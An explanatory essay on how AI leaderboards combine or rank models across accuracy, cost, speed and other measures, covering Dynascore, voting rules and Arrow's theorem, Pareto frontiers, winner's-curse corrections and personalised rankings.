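Ma and colleagues' main defence is that the exchange rates are only a starting point. When they announced the service, they wrote that there is "no single correct way to rank models". This is a reasonable answer for users who know what they want and set the weights themselves, but a weaker one for anyone who relies on the default ranking. Even a careful user can't tell from a weight alone what trade-off it implies. With the default weights, a point of F1 offsets about 48 GB of memory on NLI but about 10 GB on sentiment, and these figures change when somebody uploads a new model.

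Ma and colleagues warned that a Dynascore is meaningful only relative to other models on the same leaderboard, and that nobody should compare scores across tasks. DeBERTa scored 71.31 on sentiment and 38.83 on NLI, for instance, but this does not mean it is better at sentiment. They expected researchers to quote the score in papers as they would quote accuracy, so they planned warnings on the site and asked anyone reporting a Dynascore to give the dataset, the weights and the time.

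### Applying the score to search systems

In 2022, Santhanam, Saad-Falcon and colleagues applied the Dynascore to information retrieval, a field where costs vary much more. Their paper, *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking*, compared systems that find relevant passages in a large collection of text. Christopher Potts of Stanford co-wrote both this paper and the Dynaboard paper.

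They first tried to compare systems using published figures, but many papers reported only accuracy. Those that reported speed used different machines and methods. Two papers gave average response times of 220 and 691 milliseconds for the same system.

They then ran four systems themselves on rented Amazon servers. BM25 is an older method that matches words. DPR represents each passage as a single vector (a list of numbers), while ColBERTv2 uses a vector for every word or part of a word. BT-SPLADE-L is a neural system designed to be fast and cheap to run. They tested ColBERTv2 in small, medium and large settings, which examine 10, 100 and 1,000 candidate passages. They ran each system with one or sixteen processor threads, with and without a GPU.

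Their accuracy measure is higher the nearer the first relevant passage is to the top of ten results. They measured the average response time over 1,000 queries and calculated the rental cost of a million queries. They used negative cost and negative response time as goods, whereas Ma and colleagues would have subtracted cost and response time from a maximum. This lowers every score by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. Accuracy had half the weight, and cost and response time had a quarter each.

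On MS MARCO, a benchmark of English web searches, the medium version of ColBERTv2 on sixteen threads came first with a score of 19.127, ahead of the small version with 19.118. The best BT-SPLADE-L entry was fifth with 18.637. On XOR-TyDi, a multilingual benchmark whose questions the researchers translated into English, the large version of ColBERTv2 came first with 21.241 and BT-SPLADE-L came second with 21.119. The gap between the two systems' best entries was smaller on XOR-TyDi than on MS MARCO, although Santhanam and colleagues call the ColBERTv2 win on XOR-TyDi very decisive and the MS MARCO contest much closer.

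The winner depended on the weights, as the results for three other settings show.

| Weights (accuracy / cost / response time) | Winner on MS MARCO | Winner on XOR-TyDi |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | ColBERTv2 medium, 16 threads | ColBERTv2 large, 16 threads |
| 0.40 / 0.40 / 0.20 | ColBERTv2 small, 16 threads | BT-SPLADE-L, 16 threads |
| 0.75 / 0.01 / 0.24 | ColBERTv2 medium, 16 threads and a GPU | ColBERTv2 large, 16 threads and a GPU |

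The last row is for a user who cares little about cost. On MS MARCO, adding the GPU cut the medium ColBERTv2's response time from 63 to 36 milliseconds but raised its cost from about $10 to $123 per million queries.

Santhanam and colleagues also tried weights across the full range. On MS MARCO, the small or medium ColBERTv2 generally won when accuracy mattered most, and BT-SPLADE-L when cost and response time mattered much more. The large ColBERTv2 never won on MS MARCO but won most often on XOR-TyDi. BM25 won only when accuracy had almost no weight. These results support adjustable weights better than Dynaboard's launch results did, because users with plausible priorities could disagree about which system was best.

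Santhanam and colleagues also considered simpler rules, such as setting a maximum cost and ranking the systems below it by accuracy, or setting a minimum accuracy and ranking the systems above it by cost. They preferred weights because only a combined score ranks every system. Measuring cost in dollars also helps because users know what a dollar is worth to them. But the exchange rate between dollars and accuracy was still calculated from the systems on the list. And because rental prices change, a leaderboard that used current prices could reorder systems that had not changed.

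The proposal found some support among search researchers. In *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank*, Bruch, Lucchese and Nardini (2023) endorsed leaderboards with several measures but argued that they should also count the cost of training. The usual objection is that a team trains a model once and uses it many times, so the training cost per query is small. Bruch and colleagues replied that search models must often be retrained because their data changes. They left open how to measure this cost and how heavily to weight it.

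## The dispute over single-number rankings, 2022 to 2026

The main case for a single number is that it puts every model in order, which is why Santhanam and colleagues preferred a weighted sum. It also lets somebody choosing a model read down one column without first deciding how much speed or memory matters, although this works only if their priorities resemble those of whoever set the weights.

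Single-number rankings were still common in late 2026. A prominent example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for 25%.

| Category | Benchmarks and their weights | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (15%), AutomationBench-AA (5%), GDP.pdf (5%) | Business projects, office software, long documents |
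| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%), Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) | Changes to open-source code, command-line tasks |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%), CritPt v2 (10%) | Scientific computing, research problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience (15%), HLE-Diamond (10%) | Factual questions, hard exam questions |

All nine benchmarks measure how well a model does its tasks. Artificial Analysis reports cost separately, as an average per task. It multiplies the price of a token, the small chunk of text providers charge for, by the number of tokens a model uses, and weights the benchmarks as in the index. A model that writes more therefore costs more per task than another with the same price per token. Because the two numbers are separate, Artificial Analysis does not have to set an exchange rate between them, but readers must decide for themselves how many dollars a point on the index is worth.

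Artificial Analysis concedes that the index may not suit every use, but calls it "a more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric". The company also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. Scores also depend on which tests are included. The main index had nine tests in August 2026, but by November the company had dropped five and replaced the other four with new versions, so scores from the two dates are not comparable.

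An average can hide large differences between a model's scores. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 on the index but scores 40.6 on knowledge work and 13.0 on science. The total is therefore a poor guide for someone who needs a model for either.

### Voting in place of averaging

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, objected that averaging treats different measures as equivalent. GLUE averages several metrics, and a point on one need not mean the same as a point on another. Adding accuracy to speed requires a common unit, which the Dynascore's exchange rates are meant to provide. Rofin and colleagues also questioned whether a high score on one measure should make up for a low score on another.

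Their alternative comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences. Each task or measure acts as a voter that ranks the models, and an election rule combines the votes. They tried eight rules. Under the Borda rule, a model earns one point from each voter for every model that voter ranks below it. Under plurality, only first places count. Copeland's rule compares models in pairs, and the model that more voters rank higher wins. A model's score is its wins minus its losses. None of these rules needs a common unit, because each uses only the order of the models.

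On the GLUE leaderboard, most of the rules put the same system first as the average did. But the human baseline rose 13 places, to second, under plurality, because people had the best scores on several tasks, including the inference benchmark MNLI, though they did worse on the others. Researchers had taken the models' lead over people as a sign that GLUE was too easy, and Rofin and colleagues point out that this lead depends partly on averaging.

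They also ranked seven models in a similar way to Dynaboard, with a weight of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and fairness. They measured efficiency by power, running time, GPU use and estimated carbon emissions while training the models on GLUE's tasks. DeBERTa had the best average performance, as it had on Dynaboard, but the weighted Borda rule put the much smaller DistilBERT first, followed by ALBERT and BERT.

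Rofin and colleagues attribute the difference from Dynaboard's results to the Dynascore's weight of 0.5 on performance, which they say blocks large changes in rank. This can explain only part of the difference, because their own weight of 0.4 was not much lower. Dynaboard's exchange rates also made memory and throughput count for little on NLI. Under the Borda rule, the most efficient of seven models always gets six points more than the least efficient, however small the difference in efficiency.

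The main weakness of voting is that a trivial gap between two models counts as much as a large one. Some rules, including plurality, left many of the GLUE entries tied. Under all five voting rules that Rofin and colleagues tested for this, adding a model could reverse the order of two others, which never happened with a plain average.

Voting does help determine whether any set of weights would make a given model win, which Dynaboard's users could find out only by trial and error. On SuperGLUE, only ten of 22 systems could match or beat every rival in pairwise votes under some set of weights. T5 could do so if a user weighted two tasks, BoolQ and MultiRC, equally and ignored the rest.

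### Arrow's theorem

Some of these flaws are unavoidable for any rule that uses only rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof of this in 1950. Suppose there are at least three models and two measures, and a rule must turn any combination of the measures' rankings into one consistent overall ranking. Consistent means that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

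- If every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how each measure orders those two models.
- No single measure always decides the result.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses three models' results on logic questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, to illustrate the problem.

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
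|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Response time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Answer length (shorter is better) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

If each measure counts as one vote, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 by two to one, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. No ranking is consistent with all three results. Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects.

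Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. On world history, adding Llama-2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, which it had outranked. Llama-2 was the least accurate of the 16, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's.

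In 2024 Zhang and Hardt used Arrow's theorem to argue that benchmarks with many tasks face a trade-off between diversity and stability. Diversity is how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. Stability is how little the overall ranking changes after an irrelevant change, such as adding a weak model. A benchmark of near-identical tasks is stable but reveals little more than one of those tasks would, and varying the tasks makes the ranking more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

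Gordienko and colleagues reply that the theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, whereas real measures are related to one another. Majority voting works if the number of measures is odd and the rankings are single-peaked, meaning that the models can be arranged in a line on which each measure's ranking has one high point and falls on either side of it. On questions about human aging, for example, the line runs from a newer version of GPT-4 to an older version and then to GPT-3.5. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate, the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers, and GPT-3.5 was the fastest. No measure ranked the older GPT-4 last, so it beats each of the others by two votes to one.

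They tested this condition on 83 sets of models and 42 sets of measures. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 40.9% of the combinations. That figure overstates how often unlike measures meet the condition, because some sets contained only near-identical measures of accuracy, and these met it 99% of the time. When a set included response time or answer length, the share was 33.1%.

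Majority voting can still work when the single-peaked condition fails. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only about 40% of cases were single-peaked, but voting gave a consistent ranking in about 81%. Most of the sets had only three to five models, and the condition failed more often in larger sets, so voting would probably give a consistent ranking less often on a leaderboard with dozens of models. When there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend naming a winner if one model beats all the others, and otherwise publishing a shortlist.

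The Dynascore uses the size of differences as well as their order, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) explains that Arrow's condition about pairs excludes the size of differences, so a gap of 0.0001 counts the same as a gap of 1,000. A weighted sum with fixed exchange rates always gives a consistent order, and adding a model never reverses two others. The Dynascore recalculates its exchange rates when the list of models changes, so adding a model can reverse two others. The result about single-peaked rankings does not help the Dynascore, because it concerns majority voting. Zhang and Hardt's trade-off is more relevant, because they also found it in benchmarks that average scores.

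### Accuracy against cost

Even a stable total does not show what a user would gain by paying more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) plots accuracy against cost instead of combining them. The leaderboard covers AI agents, which combine a model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and controls its steps. As on Dynaboard, the operators run the entries themselves. Their software uses hundreds of virtual machines at once, records every model call and adds up the charges. They made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, for about $40,000 in total.

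For each benchmark they drew the Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without losing on another. A model off the frontier is a poor choice for anyone who cares only about those measures. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive model was on it for only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap to run, was on it for seven. Paying for a higher reasoning setting left accuracy unchanged or reduced it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

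The scaffold also greatly affected cost. On one web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, and their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

Kapoor and colleagues define the frontier slightly more strictly than usual. They join the best agents with straight lines, because a user could send some tasks to one agent and the rest to another. An agent below the line is off their frontier even if no single rival beats it. An agent's position also depends on prices, which change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks instead of one. They left out speed because running so many agents at once could distort it.

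A frontier does not rank the models on it, and it tends to exclude fewer models as the number of measures grows. On Dynaboard's five measures, the frontier includes five of the seven models in the NLI results and excludes only T5 and FastText. The majority baseline is on the frontier because it is the fastest and never changes its answer. A frontier can still be combined with a weighted score. If all the weights are positive, the model with the highest weighted score is always on the frontier, so an operator can use the frontier to remove poor choices and then rank the rest by users' weights.

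### Ties at the top

Another complaint is that leaderboards reward luck. In his 2022 blog post *I dont like leaderboards*, Ehud Reiter argued that a researcher who runs a thousand experiments will probably get a few good results by chance. He thought a well-run contest could prevent this by hiding the test data and having someone else do the evaluation, which hosted evaluation can also do.

In *SOTA or Luck?* (SOTA stands for "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) show that luck inflates the top score even without repeated attempts. A benchmark's tasks are a sample, and some models happen to do better on that sample than they would on other tasks of the same kind. The model in first place is likely to be one of these, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

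Xu and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks that had 173 entries at the time. They drew 5,000 random samples of about 270 tasks each and ranked the entries on every sample. They compared the winner's score on each sample with the same entry's score on the full benchmark. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the top score of 79.2%. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

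Two entries shared first place, but each took only about 30% of the first places across the samples, compared with 26% for the third-place entry. Xu and colleagues group entries with overlapping ranges of plausible ranks into tiers, and 13 of the 173 entries fell in the top tier. Several models shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined. The largest top tier had 19 of 81 models, on an instruction-following test with only 50 tasks.

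A tier's size depends on how much uncertainty the rank ranges allow for. Xu and colleagues use ranges that cover at least 80% of an entry's ranks across the samples. With 95% coverage, the top tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24. Entries in the same tier may differ in ability, but the benchmark has too few tasks to order them reliably. Adding tasks helps, but halving the inflation takes about four times as many.

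To check their correction, they chose winners using half of each benchmark's tasks and scored those winners on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. It does not account for the repeated attempts that Reiter described, or for models that trained on the test questions. Sampling luck can also affect the Dynascore by producing a near-tie in performance, which can change the exchange rates used for every model.

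### Indexes and real work

Reiter also argued that leaderboard scores poorly predicted how useful a system would be in practice. Epoch AI, a research group, found a recent example when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

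The tasks in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) include graphic design and planning research projects. According to the paper, these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, whereas benchmarks often use tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models to do well on benchmarks. In the results Hong, Burnham and Bye published in October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

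Breaking an index into parts can reveal differences that the total hides. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering.

Epoch's tasks cover one employer's work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields where they expected advanced AI to be most valuable, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite being weak at software engineering, so its rank depends on which fields the benchmark includes. Choosing which work to test therefore raises the same problem as choosing weights.

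### Rankings for a particular user

Like the Dynascore, two later projects aim to show which model is best for a particular user, but they use different methods. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ranks models for a single prompt or for everything a user has asked. Its data came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Only 0.6% of prompts on the site involve SQL, a language for database queries, so the site's overall ranking is of little help to someone choosing a model for SQL. A separate SQL ranking would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which would take months to collect.

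Frick and colleagues instead trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to predict the ranking from the prompt. The trained model gives each of 130 models a score for the prompt, and the difference between two models' scores determines the predicted probability that voters will prefer one model's answer to the other's. To rank models for a particular person, the method predicts the results for each prompt in their history and finds the one set of scores that best fits all the predictions.

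A system can also use the same predictions to choose a model for each new prompt while keeping the average cost below a limit. In January 2025 a system that did this took first place on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the previous leader. The user must set a budget but does not need an exchange rate between quality and cost. However, the rankings are personalized only to the questions a user asks. Two people who ask the same questions get the same ranking, even if one prefers short answers and the other long ones, because the system learns what voters in general prefer.

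METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, returned to utility functions in a note of July 2026. Agents can often score higher by spending more, so a score at one level of spending may be misleading. METR describes an "expenditure-adjusted score", which is the score that a user would value as much, if it were free, as the agent at its best level of spending. If *s*(*x*) is the agent's score after spending *x*, and *U* is the user's utility, the adjusted score *ŝ* satisfies:

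*U*(*ŝ*, 0) = the maximum of *U*(*s*(*x*), *x*) over all levels of spending *x*

Suppose a user would pay $2 for each extra point, and an agent scores 60 for $10, 70 for $20 and 72 for $40. Subtracting half a point for every dollar gives 55, 60 and 52. The user should spend $20, and the adjusted score is 60.

Like the Dynascore, METR's method uses indifference curves to combine unlike measures. The Dynascore estimates the trade-off from the listed models, but METR's method requires someone to state it, so adding another agent doesn't change the existing scores. The utility function also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. METR notes that an improvement from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%, which fixed weights cannot express. If extra spending barely changes the scores, METR considers the raw score sufficient.

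METR also describes basing the trade-off on the cost of human work. An agent's value is then the most a user can save by paying for it instead of paying a person to reach the same score. This method requires data on how people's scores rise with spending, and it fails when an agent reaches scores that people cannot match at any price.
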